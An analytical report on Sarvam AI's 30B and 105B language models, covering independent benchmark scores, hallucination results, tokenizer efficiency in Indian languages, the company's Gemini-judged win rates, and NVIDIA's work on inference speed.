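Artificial Analysis published its results on 2 April. Its Intelligence Index combined ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general knowledge. The table shows scores for Sarvam's models in reasoning mode and for the reasoning models Artificial Analysis chose as their peers.

| Around 100B parameters | Index | Around 30B parameters | Index |
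|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B A3B 2507 | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **18** | **Sarvam 30B** | **12** |

Both models improved on Sarvam-M, which scored 8. The 30B did so even though it activates about a tenth as many parameters per token as Sarvam-M.

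The 105B did best on agentic work. It scored 25 on Artificial Analysis' agentic index, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air with 21 and INTELLECT-3 with 20. If that index is the same as the agents category, the 105B averaged about 16 on the other three categories and GLM-4.5-Air about 24, so the 105B's overall deficit to GLM-4.5-Air came entirely from those three.

The agentic tests included GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and slides like those that people make in 44 occupations. A judge compares two models' work without knowing which model made which, and the results become Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With a rating gap of d points, the higher-rated model's expected share of wins is:

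1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 105B was rated 773 and GLM-4.5-Air 665, so the 105B should win about 65% of comparisons between the two. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led the ranking in January with 1442. At that rating, GPT-5.2 should win about 98% of comparisons with the 105B.

The worst result was on TerminalBench Hard, which tests difficult tasks on a computer's command line. The 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time and the 30B 2.3%, compared with 9.1% for INTELLECT-3 and 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. All four percentages fit 132 attempts per model, which would mean two successes for the 105B, three for the 30B and 27 for GLM-4.5-Air. The 30B's lead over the 105B is therefore probably chance, but GLM-4.5-Air's lead over both is too large to be.

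### Wrong answers and no answers

The 105B also did badly on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Most knowledge tests give a wrong answer and a missing answer the same score, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) was designed to measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Its score is:

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

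A model that always replied "I don't know" would score 0. The 105B scored −60 and the 30B −72.

The 105B's score of −60 means it answered at most 20% of the questions correctly. It would have got 20% right and 80% wrong if it answered every question, and fewer right if it declined any. The 30B answered at most 14% correctly.

Artificial Analysis attributes the negative scores to the models answering far more questions than they should. That is only part of the explanation, because the 105B also knew much less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led this test in January with a score of 13. Gemini gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it came first because it got 54% of all questions right. If the 105B guessed at the same rate, its score of −60 means that it got about 15% right.

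In this example, declining half of the questions it got wrong would still raise the 105B's score from −60 to about −22. The hallucination rate counted for 6.25% of the Intelligence Index, so the same change would have added almost 3 points to the model's index score of 18, more than half of its gap to GLM-4.5-Air. The larger problem for users is that the 105B is likely to give confident wrong answers to obscure questions, such as those about a minor point of law, unless it can look them up on the web.

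### Do the rivals use more active parameters?

Artificial Analysis qualified its ranking of the 105B by noting that the model's four peers all activate more parameters per token. Activating fewer parameters would make the 105B cheaper to run, which might make up for its lower score.

But the claim is wrong for gpt-oss-120B, the model at the top of the table. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* lists 5.1 billion active parameters for it, about half of the 105B's 10.3 billion. Mistral also gives a lower figure for Mistral Small 4, about 6 billion. The claim is true of INTELLECT-3, which activates 12 billion, and of GLM-4.5-Air, the model it was built from. The two highest-scoring models therefore need less arithmetic per token than the 105B, so a lower computing requirement does not explain the 105B's low score.

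Artificial Analysis made a similar claim for the 30B, and the published figures support it. Qwen3 32B uses all of its parameters for every token. The other three peers activate about 3 billion, and *Pairing Matters* (2026) gives that figure for GLM-4.7-Flash. Sarvam gives 2.4 billion for the 30B, but including the output token table would raise this to about 3.4 billion, so whether the 30B has any advantage here depends on how each company counts active parameters.

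### Why the two sets of results differ

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its index because the leading models scored too well on them to be distinguished from one another. Two months later, Sarvam used all three to present its models. The 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on each of them, but these results did not count towards the April index.

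Scores on such "saturated" tests bunch together near the top. On MMLU Pro, the four models in Sarvam's comparison are within two points of each other, although their index scores show large differences on harder work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models and that it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks to compare models from different eras. A model released in 2026 can match an older rival on tests from 2024 and 2025 but trail it on newer ones, particularly if its developers used the older tests to guide their work.

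Scores also depend on a test's format. The 105B scored 90.6 on MMLU, the older version of MMLU Pro, but answered at most 20% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. MMLU questions cover textbook knowledge and come with four possible answers, so a model can rule some out or guess with a 25% chance of success. AA-Omniscience questions require specialised facts and have no answer options.

Scores on agentic tests also depend on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools, passes on its commands and returns the output. Sarvam ran SWE-bench with the SWE-Agent harness and reported 50.6 for gpt-oss-120B and 34.0 for gpt-oss-20B. When OpenAI released those models, it reported 62.4 and 60.7 with its own setup. It also found that the larger model's score fell to 47.9 at the lowest of three reasoning settings. Sarvam doesn't state which setting it used for the OpenAI models, so its table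 may understate their performance. Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120B at the highest setting.

BrowseComp has a similar problem, because a model can only find what its search engine returns. The download pages list the settings for Sarvam's tests but don't name the search engine or describe the browsing program. Some rivals, such as DeepSeek R1 at 3.2, probably scored very low because they had little training in web search. The 105B's lead over them is an advantage for someone building a search assistant, but not a sign of greater general ability.

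The other settings probably mattered less. For most tests, Sarvam set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens, to 1.0 and allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens. For agentic tests, it used a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value, and the longest output the developer allows. Such differences can move a score by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 1.5%.

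Settings and saturation also can't explain why GLM-4.5-Air did so much better than the 105B on TerminalBench Hard, since both models took the same test. Sarvam's results show a milder form of the same weakness, with GLM-4.5-Air 12.6 points ahead on SWE-bench. In both Sarvam's and Artificial Analysis's results, gpt-oss-120B is the strongest of the shared rivals, and the 105B does well at customer-service tasks and similar agentic work. The two sets differ mainly on whether the 105B is better than GLM-4.5-Air overall. For general knowledge and coding in English, the Artificial Analysis result is the better guide, because an outside company chose the tests and ran them the same way for every model.

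Neither comparison measures performance in Indian languages, which Sarvam emphasized most. The Intelligence Index is an English-language suite, and Indian languages have their own tests.

### Against the open-weight models of late 2026

The 105B scored far below the best open-weight models even in the month Artificial Analysis tested it. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 on 30 April, three times the 105B's score. Both are much larger than the 105B. GPT-5.5, the leading proprietary model, scored 60.

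The 105B's score of 18 can't be compared with later index scores, because Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder. In June, it replaced TerminalBench Hard, GDPval-AA and its version of Tau2 with newer tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, private questions that developers can't train on made up 40% of the index. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a change in score between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

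Comparing the 105B's April score directly with scores on the current index would be misleading. The 105B scored 18 in April, and K2 Horizon, an open-weight model with 375 billion parameters, scores 18 on the current index, according to *开放权重模型比较*, Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language comparison of open-weight models. But *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that K2 Horizon beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a banking version of the customer-service test. On the current index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has about a quarter as many parameters as the 105B, scores 20.

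Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to put people who took different exam papers on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives these scores for 3 December: Claude Fable 5.2, the best proprietary model, 368; Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 337; and Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States, 323.

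Among open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL leads with 284. It has 120 billion parameters and activates 12 billion, so it is close to the 105B in size and running cost. The 105B's rivals from the spring are well below Nemotron, with gpt-oss-120B at 240, Qwen3-Next-80B at 225 and INTELLECT-3 at 221.

Artificial Analysis' page on Sarvam shows no current index score for the 105B. INTELLECT-3 was four points ahead of the 105B in April, so the original weights would probably score somewhat below 221 on the Progress Index, more than 60 points behind the best model of similar size. Sarvam's API now serves the November weights, so the March and April scores don't apply to the model developers get through it.

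## How well the models handle Indian languages

The tokenizer is the easiest part of Sarvam's work on Indian languages to check, because anyone can download it and count the tokens it produces.

### Why Indian scripts break into pieces

Most language models use a tokenizer made by byte-pair encoding. The method starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It finds the two tokens that most often appear side by side in a sample of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Every English letter is a token from the start, so merging frequent pairs such as "th" soon produces whole words. A letter in most Indian scripts takes three bytes, so the method needs two merges to form the letter and several more to form a word. These merges compete for places in the vocabulary with pairs from every other language in the sample.

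*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports that Mistral's tokenizer, which Sarvam-M kept, has about 131,000 tokens but none for the Odia script, probably because the sample it was built from contained so little Odia. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, three for each Odia character. Shravan's own tokenizer has the same number of tokens but reserves 725 for Odia, and it needs only 21 for the same sentence.

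### Measuring fertility

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures this splitting. The ideal is 1.0, according to *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages* (2024), since most words would then be single tokens. Shravan ran 11 tokenizers on FLORES-200, which has the same 2,009 sentences in every language, and none reached 1.0, even in English. The table shows eight of them, with the average for 11 Indian languages in the last column.

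| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | 11 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 4.92 | 7.61 | 5.10 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 10.00 | 13.60 | 9.36 |
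| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 12.28 | 16.78 | 10.43 |

The 30B's tokenizer came first on average, and again on a second set of sentences. Shravan was promoting a rival tokenizer, which came fourth, so there is little reason to suspect bias towards Sarvam.

The tokenizer's savings vary by language. In Hindi, it needs 15% fewer tokens than gpt-oss-120B and the same number as Gemma 3. In Odia, it needs 59% fewer than Gemma 3 and about a ninth as many as Sarvam-M, but Odia is a small part of most collections of Indian text. Shravan's percentages imply that the tokenizer needs about 40% fewer tokens than Sarvam-M on a collection of 27 million documents in which more than half the words are in Hindi or Bengali.

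Sarvam AI claims especially large gains in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Only the Odia claim has outside support, because Shravan's test did not include the other two languages. An outside check matters because results vary with the text. For Sarvam-1, Sarvam AI reported 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word across the supported languages, while Shravan measured 1.4 to 2.8.

The test also covers only native scripts. *The Art of Breaking Words* (2025) notes that people increasingly use Latin letters in informal digital writing. A low fertility for Hindi in Devanagari doesn't show how well the tokenizer handles Latin spellings such as *nahi* or *nahin*.

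Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a poor way to compare a tokenizer's efficiency across languages. Tamil uses suffixes for many things that Hindi expresses with separate words, so its words are longer. In Shravan's documents, the average word takes up 24 bytes in Tamil and 13 in Hindi. A token from the 30B's tokenizer covers about 10 bytes of Tamil and 9 of Hindi, so the tokenizer is about equally efficient in both.

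### A likely link to Google's tokenizer

The 30B's fertility (the average number of tokens per word) matches Gemma 3's to two decimal places in English and in five Indian languages written in the Devanagari, Bengali and Tamil scripts: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Assamese and Tamil. The 30B's fertility is lower than Gemma 3's in all six languages that use other scripts. Both vocabularies have about 262,000 tokens.

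A coincidence is unlikely to follow the boundaries between scripts, so Sarvam probably started with Google's tokenizer and added tokens for the scripts it handled badly. The company already knew Gemma 3 well, having fine-tuned it to translate into Indian languages, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Comparing the two vocabulary files would show whether Sarvam reused the tokenizer. Reuse would not mean that Sarvam also took Gemma's trained parameters, because a model has to learn the vector for each token during training. But it would be an exception to the claim in the release post, which doesn't mention Gemma, that the system was built from scratch.

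The tokenizer is less efficient outside ordinary prose. Shravan found that it needs 13% to 21% more tokens than Shravan's own tokenizer for Python problems and school mathematics. Shravan attributes this to a lack of room for code after about 51,000 tokens went to Indian scripts. That is doubtful, because the other 210,000 or so tokens still outnumber Shravan's entire vocabulary. For mathematics, a better explanation is that Shravan's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so 1234567890 becomes four tokens.

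### What a 100-word reply costs

A 100-word reply takes 400 tokens at a fertility of 4 tokens per word, which is Llama 3.1's value for Marathi. It takes 150 tokens at a fertility of 1.5, which is between Sarvam 30B's values for Hindi and Punjabi.

Sarvam AI charges an introductory ₹25 per million output tokens for the 105B. The table uses that price for both replies and an assumed output speed of 50 tokens a second.

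| | Fertility 4 | Fertility 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the reply | 400 | 150 |
| Cost of one million replies | ₹10,000 | ₹3,750 |
| Time to write the whole reply | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time to write the first ten words | 0.8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The difference in cost matters mainly to companies that handle millions of conversations, since even the more expensive reply costs one hundredth of a rupee. A shorter delay would help in every telephone call. A voice agent can start speaking once it has the first few words, so the caller would wait half a second less, and the model would also have fewer tokens to read in the caller's question.

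The example assumes that price per token and speed are the same. In practice, a company with an inefficient tokenizer may charge less per token or run a faster model. The tokenizer's advantage also doesn't apply to any reasoning the model does in English before it answers.

### Sarvam's test of answer quality

A model can encode Odia in few tokens and still write it badly. To measure answer quality, Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English and translated each into the 22 scheduled languages, in both the native script and Latin letters, so each prompt has 44 versions.

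| Subject | English prompts | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 50 | 2,200 |
| Science and engineering | 20 | 880 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 880 |
| Coding | 20 | 880 |
| Total | 110 | 4,840 |

For each item, Google's Gemini 3 compared an answer from a Sarvam model with one from another model. It judged them on four criteria:

- fluency
- use of the correct language and script
- usefulness, which covers relevance, completeness and correctness
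- verbosity

Sarvam worried that judging the correctness of complex answers directly in less-resourced languages would give inconsistent results, so it had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write reference answers in English. Gemini used these only when judging usefulness.

The 105B won 90% of comparisons on average and the 30B won 89%. On science, mathematics and coding, the 105B won 84% and the 30B won 87%. Sarvam doesn't name the opponents in the text of the release post or in the API documentation, which repeats the averages. This is a serious omission because a win rate depends on the opponent. The smaller model may have done better on the technical subjects because Sarvam compared each model with rivals of its own size.

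The questions are on Hugging Face in the IndiVibe dataset. QuantTrio's *sarvam-30b-AWQ* (2026), the page for a compressed copy of the 30B, names IndiVibe as the text used to calibrate the compression. Another compressed copy's page lists IndiVibe's four parts as chat, code, maths and STEM, which match the subjects in the table. Agarwal and Jain describe IndiVibe as a "human-preference" evaluation, but Sarvam says it used Gemini to choose the preferred answers.

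### What a 90% win rate supports

With 4,840 items, the result looks very precise. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With n = 4,840, the margin of error is 0.8 percentage points. But the 44 versions of a prompt aren't independent, because a model that can't solve a geometry problem in Hindi probably can't solve it in Tamil either. Counting only the 110 original prompts gives a margin of 5.6 points, and the real figure lies between the two. For the 60 technical prompts, the margin could be as much as 9 points, so the 30B's lead over the 105B there may be due to chance. Both models score far above 50% even with the widest of these margins, so Gemini's preference for their answers is clearly not due to chance.

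The reason for this preference is less clear, since only one of the four criteria, usefulness, covers correctness. If all four count equally, the 105B could have reached 90% by winning every comparison on fluency, script and verbosity but only 60% on usefulness. Its 84% on the technical subjects could include a usefulness win rate of just 36%. These are the lowest usefulness rates the averages allow, and the true ones are probably higher.

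The 105B's lead appears to have been largest in general chat. If every prompt counts equally, it must have won about 97% of the chat comparisons to average 90% overall. Chat answers depend more on tone and phrasing than mathematical solutions do. Sarvam had also rewarded short answers during reinforcement learning, which may have helped the model on verbosity.

Fluency and script are still worth measuring, because a correct answer is useless to someone who can't read its script, and a stilted one may put people off using the product. The test supports the claim that Gemini rates the Sarvam models' writing in Indian languages more highly, but it doesn't show that their answers are correct more often.

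### Can Gemini judge Bodo?

A strong AI judge is a reasonable substitute for a panel of readers in Hindi or Tamil, but there is reason to doubt its judgment in the smallest languages. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 smaller Indian languages, taken from a national exam for university teachers and prospective doctoral students. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 58% where guessing would give 25%, but it scored only 48% in Bodo and 53% in Santali.

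These scores don't show that Gemini 3 misjudged Sarvam's answers. It is a newer model, and recognising fluent Bodo is a different task from answering exam questions about Bodo literature. The English reference answers also helped it judge content, but for fluency it had to rely on its own knowledge of the language. Sarvam could test Gemini's judgments by having native speakers judge a few hundred of the same pairs in each small language and measuring how often they agree with Gemini, but the release post reports no such test.

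The same exam results suggest that it may be easy to beat other models in a small language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 28% in Bodo, barely better than guessing. If the models Sarvam's were compared with were similarly weak, a Sarvam model could win most comparisons in Bodo and still write it poorly.

### The trouble with translated prompts

All 110 prompts were first written in English, so, like translated training text, they may miss local subjects, and their meaning may have changed in translation. *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of meaning in database questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated into Indian languages. A Marathi question asked about sorghum instead of maize, and a Bengali one asked for a list in ascending instead of descending order.

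In Sarvam's test, an error like this could penalise the better answer, because a model that correctly answered the Marathi question about sorghum would seem wrong beside an English reference answer about maize. Dawar and colleagues had two native speakers check every translation that a screening program flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, and discarded the bad ones. Sarvam's post doesn't describe any check of its translations.

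### An exam where the 30B came second

Sarvam published one result from an Indian-language test that it did not design. MILU has about 79,000 questions in 11 Indian languages, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. The page for the compressed 30B from Sarvam AI gives these scores:

| Model | MILU score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 82.6 |
| **Sarvam 30B** | **76.8** |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.6 |
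| gpt-oss-20B | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 69.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 69.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 64.8 |

The 30B did well on the MILU benchmark, but it scored almost six points below a Qwen model of about the same size. This conflicts with a claim, on the same page as the score, that the 30B has state-of-the-art performance for its size across 22 Indian languages. Sarvam makes a similar claim in its release post and leaves MILU out of the table there. It has not published a MILU score for the 105B.

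The MILU result and the 89% win rate can both be right, because MILU is a multiple-choice test. A model has to understand the question and know the answer, but it doesn't have to write a good sentence in Telugu. Qwen3 was trained on more than twice as much text as the 30B and seems to know more. But its tokenizer is one of the least efficient for Indian scripts, and judging by the fertility averages, it needs more than four times as many tokens as the 30B for the same passage. A developer choosing between them for an Indian-language service would have to weigh accuracy against cost and how natural the answers sound.

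### What outsiders have tested

Independent evidence is scarce. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain rated the testing of Indian models in eight areas and gave Indian languages zero out of two for independent verification. They also gave zero for standardisation, because each developer reports different tests. For example, Sarvam uses IndiVibe, Krutrim uses BharatBench, and BharatGen uses a collection that includes Hindi versions of English tests. Without a shared test, nobody can rank the Indian models by their published scores.

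The December 2025 version of the IndicParam paper evaluates 20 models, none of them from Sarvam, and predates the release of Sarvam 30B. Agarwal and Jain nevertheless list IndicParam as a test that covers Sarvam 30B.

Dawar and colleagues tested the 105B on their benchmark, which measures whether a model can turn a question into SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. A typical question asks which districts in Chhattisgarh had a rice yield above a certain level in 1970. The benchmark runs the model's query on a real database and checks the result. It has 20 databases built from Indian public data, and questions in English, Hinglish, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Marathi.

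On a sample of 500 tasks, Sarvam 105B got 20.0% right in English. Its average score in the five Indian languages other than Hinglish was 7.0 percentage points lower, a drop of about a third.

The four models in the main experiment averaged 64.6% in English and about 55% in the same five languages, or about 15% fewer correct answers. They were tested on a different set of tasks from the 105B, so comparing their 64.6% with its 20.0% doesn't fairly measure how far it trails them. The drop from English is more informative. The 105B still worked noticeably better in English, even though Sarvam gave extra weight to Indian languages in training.

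Some of that drop could come from the databases' English table and column names, which often share words with a question in English but not with one in Telugu. Dawar and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because models given hints about the data scored close to their English level in six other non-English languages on the same databases. Two of the models in the main experiment still did worse in Indian languages than in English even when they were told the right tables and values.

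This test measures coding as much as language, and coding was already one of the 105B's weak points. It doesn't measure how well the model explains a government scheme in Marathi or follows a complaint in Hinglish. Sarvam built both models for that kind of conversation, but no outside test of either model has covered it.

### Ten languages or 22?

Descriptions of the models often say that they support 22 Indian languages. That merges three separate claims.

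| Claim | Indian languages | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer coverage | 22 | The tokenizer can encode the language efficiently |
| Benchmark coverage | 22 | Sarvam has compared the models' answers in the language |
| API support | 10 | Sarvam offers the language to customers |

Encoding a language efficiently doesn't teach a model that language. The vector for a Santali token starts out as random numbers and improves only if the token appears in the training text. Santali has 7.7 million speakers, but FineWeb2, a large open collection of web text, contains only about 800,000 words of it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. The same collection has 334 million words of Odia and 1.5 billion of Marathi. Sarvam may have added synthetic text in Santali.

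Sarvam's descriptions of the models' language coverage differ. The page for the compressed 30B claims strong results in all 22 languages, and NVIDIA describes Sarvam's goal as models for "nearly two-dozen languages". But Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)*, the old API page for the smaller model, describes it as trained on the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The release post is less strict about the ten-language limit, so Sarvam probably collected and generated text mainly in those ten, with a much smaller share in the other twelve.

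It is uncertain which ten languages the two models officially support, because their API pages don't list them. In the 2011 census, Urdu was among India's ten most-spoken languages and Punjabi was eleventh, but Sarvam-1 supported Punjabi and not Urdu. If Sarvam kept the same ten for the new models, their official list leaves out Urdu, which has about 50 million speakers in India.

The benchmark suggests that the models have some ability in the other twelve languages. If all 22 languages count equally, the 105B must have won at least 82% of comparisons in those twelve to average 90%, even if it won every comparison in the ten supported ones. That is a large lead over the unnamed opponents, but Gemini is least reliable as a judge in these twelve languages, and other models are weakest in them. The result therefore doesn't establish that the 105B's Santali is good enough to use. A developer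 who needs Santali would have to ask Santali speakers to try the model.

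## Running the models on servers and laptops

A telephone agent has to answer quickly. People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, so a caller notices a pause of a second or two and may start talking again. The language model has only part of that time, because the agent must also transcribe the caller's speech and voice the reply.

Sarvam and NVIDIA required the 30B to produce the first token of a reply within 1 second, and each later token within 15 milliseconds of the one before, for 95% of requests. If a system only just meets the first limit and slow replies occur at random, a call with 20 replies has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one pause longer than a second.

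A gap of 15 milliseconds between tokens means 67 tokens a second. With Sarvam's tokenizer, that is nearly 50 Hindi words a second, far faster than anyone speaks. The speed matters most when the caller has to wait for a whole passage. An agent that looks up an account balance must finish writing its request to the bank's system before the lookup can start. A 128-token request takes 1.9 seconds, and 500 tokens of reasoning would leave the caller in silence for 7.5 seconds. Sarvam AI now offers a variant of the 105B for voice agents that always runs with reasoning off.

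### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving a request has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt and fills the KV cache. The program already has all the prompt's tokens, so the GPU can process thousands of them together. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The phases strain different parts of a GPU. A GPU has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it. An H100 can fetch up to 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights, and perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Each token takes two operations per weight, so the GPU has to use each weight for about 300 tokens per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy.

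A prompt of 3,584 tokens, the length NVIDIA and Sarvam assumed for voice traffic, gives each of the 30B's experts an average of 168 tokens. With two or more such prompts in a batch, the GPU's arithmetic limits speed. In decode, each caller adds only one token per step, so 32 simultaneous callers give each expert an average of 1.5 tokens, and the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory. A dense model would use every weight it fetched for all 32 callers, so mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching than dense models do, at least until batches are very large.

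By a rough estimate, a single H100 would miss the 15-millisecond limit with 16-bit weights. If the router spreads its choices evenly, 32 callers use about 78% of the experts in each layer at every step. The GPU would then have to fetch about 52 gigabytes per step, including the callers' caches, which takes at least 15.5 milliseconds. Developers can shrink the weights through quantization, which rounds them to fewer bits. At 8 bits, the GPU fetches about 26 gigabytes, which takes 8 milliseconds.

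### Speeding up a layer

The joint work started with the 30B running on two H100s in SGLang, an open-source program that serves language models to many users at once. SGLang caches the keys and values for text that many requests share, such as an agent's standing instructions, so the model processes that text only once. Each GPU held half the experts and a full copy of the attention parameters. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 simultaneous requests gave the best chance of meeting the limits.

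The engineers then timed every step inside a layer during prefill, with 32 requests running. The table gives the times in microseconds before and after their changes.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare queries, keys and values | 186 | 185 |
| Normalise queries and keys, add position encoding | 414 | 54 |
| Attention | 322 | 296 |
| Merge the attention heads | 114 | 112 |
| Exchange results between GPUs | 517 | 499 |
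| Choose the experts | 560 | 134 |
| Run the routed experts | 1,103 | 1,080 |
| Run the shared expert | 216 | 215 |
| **Whole layer** | **3,432** | **2,575** |

The experts and attention, which do most of the arithmetic, were already running well. The waste was in two steps that need little arithmetic. A GPU runs small programs called kernels. Launching each kernel takes time, and one kernel often writes its results to memory only for the next to read them back.

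Choosing six experts out of 128 took several kernels, which the engineers fused into one. They also put a full copy of the router on each GPU, so the GPUs no longer had to communicate before choosing. The copy takes up almost no memory, since a layer's router has only about half a million parameters. Another fused kernel normalises the queries and keys and rotates them to encode position, without sending them back to main memory in between. Together, the routing and position-encoding changes account for 92% of the time saved.

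A layer now takes 25% less time. NVIDIA's heading lists a 34% reduction, but that figure is roughly the gain in speed. The layer total includes all 215 microseconds of the shared expert, even though it now runs while the router selects the other experts, so the actual time could be up to 134 microseconds shorter.

Over the model's 19 layers, the saving comes to about 16 milliseconds per pass. A single caller wouldn't notice that, but if 20 prompts were waiting and the GPUs processed one per pass, the last caller would wait about a third of a second less.

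### Sharing the GPUs between the two phases

By default, SGLang finishes processing a batch of prompts before it resumes generating answers. The GPU's arithmetic units are then underused during generation, and its memory bandwidth may be underused during prompt processing. The engineers switched on mixed batching, which processes part of a new prompt alongside the next tokens of answers in progress. Total throughput rose by 15%, mainly because new requests spent less time in the queue.

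However, a large piece of prompt can delay everyone else's next token. In this case the delay was small and stayed within the 15-millisecond limit. The method suits voice traffic because the assumed request has 28 input tokens for every output token. NVIDIA advises using smaller pieces, or switching the feature off, for services that write long answers.

A larger gain came from using one GPU to process prompts and another to generate answers. At 8 bits the 30B takes up about 32 gigabytes, so each 80-gigabyte H100 could hold a full copy of the model, with no need to divide the experts between GPUs. This removed the exchanges between GPUs inside every layer, which had taken about a fifth of the layer's time even after the other improvements. Processing prompts also no longer interrupted the generation of answers.

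Each user's answer then arrived 1.5 times as fast as in the original set-up, and the wait for the first token fell sharply. The first GPU has to send each request's KV cache to the second, but the cache is only about 70 megabytes, and the direct link between two H100s can carry it in well under a millisecond. NVIDIA found that this arrangement worked best for the 30B with this traffic and these limits. It would be harder to use for the 105B, because each copy needs at least two H100s even at 8 bits.

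### Where the fourfold gain came from

NVIDIA reports a fourfold gain in throughput. The software changes doubled throughput on H100s. Switching to a single Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100, and rounding the weights to 4 bits doubled it again.

The comparison holds each user's speed at 75 tokens a second, or about 13 milliseconds per token, because a server can nearly always produce more in total by accepting more users and serving each more slowly. When users get faster answers than this, moving to Blackwell multiplies total output by 2.8 instead of two.

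NVIDIA doesn't separate the effect of the new chip from that of the 4-bit weights, which would be hard to do because Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic that the H100 lacks. Blackwell also reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as the H100. NVIDIA says its 4-bit format, NVFP4, keeps accuracy high, but gives no test scores for the 30B before and after rounding.

The half of the gain that comes from software is more useful in India, where the H100 is the most widely installed NVIDIA GPU. Part of that half reflects a slow baseline, which used standard code not tuned for Sarvam's architecture. The other half requires a Blackwell GPU, which is newer and more expensive, so doubling the throughput does not halve the cost.

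### Sarvam's comparison with Qwen3

Sarvam AI published its own measurements of the 30B on three kinds of hardware, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as the baseline.

| Hardware | Reported lead of the 30B |
|---|---|
| H100 | 3 to 6 times the throughput per GPU |
| L40S, a cheaper server GPU | 1.5 to 3 times the throughput |
| MacBook Pro M3, 4-bit weights | 20% to 40% more tokens per second |

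On the H100, Sarvam compared total output per GPU at equal speed per user, which is the right comparison for a company paying for GPUs. For the L40S it mentions only "typical operating points", and for the MacBook only common lengths of text. The MacBook figure may not be a comparison with Qwen3, since Sarvam attributes it to its "optimized runtime" without saying what that runtime was compared with. None of the tests ran the two phases on separate GPUs.

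Sarvam's description doesn't identify the Qwen3 model. It was probably the 30-billion-parameter one that Sarvam used in its other tests. If so, the design alone makes a lead for Sarvam 30B plausible, because that Qwen model needs five times as much KV cache. With 8-bit weights, an L40S, which has 48 gigabytes of memory, can hold the caches of at most 24 conversations of 32K tokens with Sarvam 30B and at most five with Qwen.

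This fits Sarvam's finding that the lead on the L40S was larger for long requests (28K tokens of input and 4K of output). Sarvam says most real requests are around that length. But in its work with NVIDIA, it assumed that requests to voice agents are about an eighth as long, so a telephone service should expect a lead nearer the bottom of the range.

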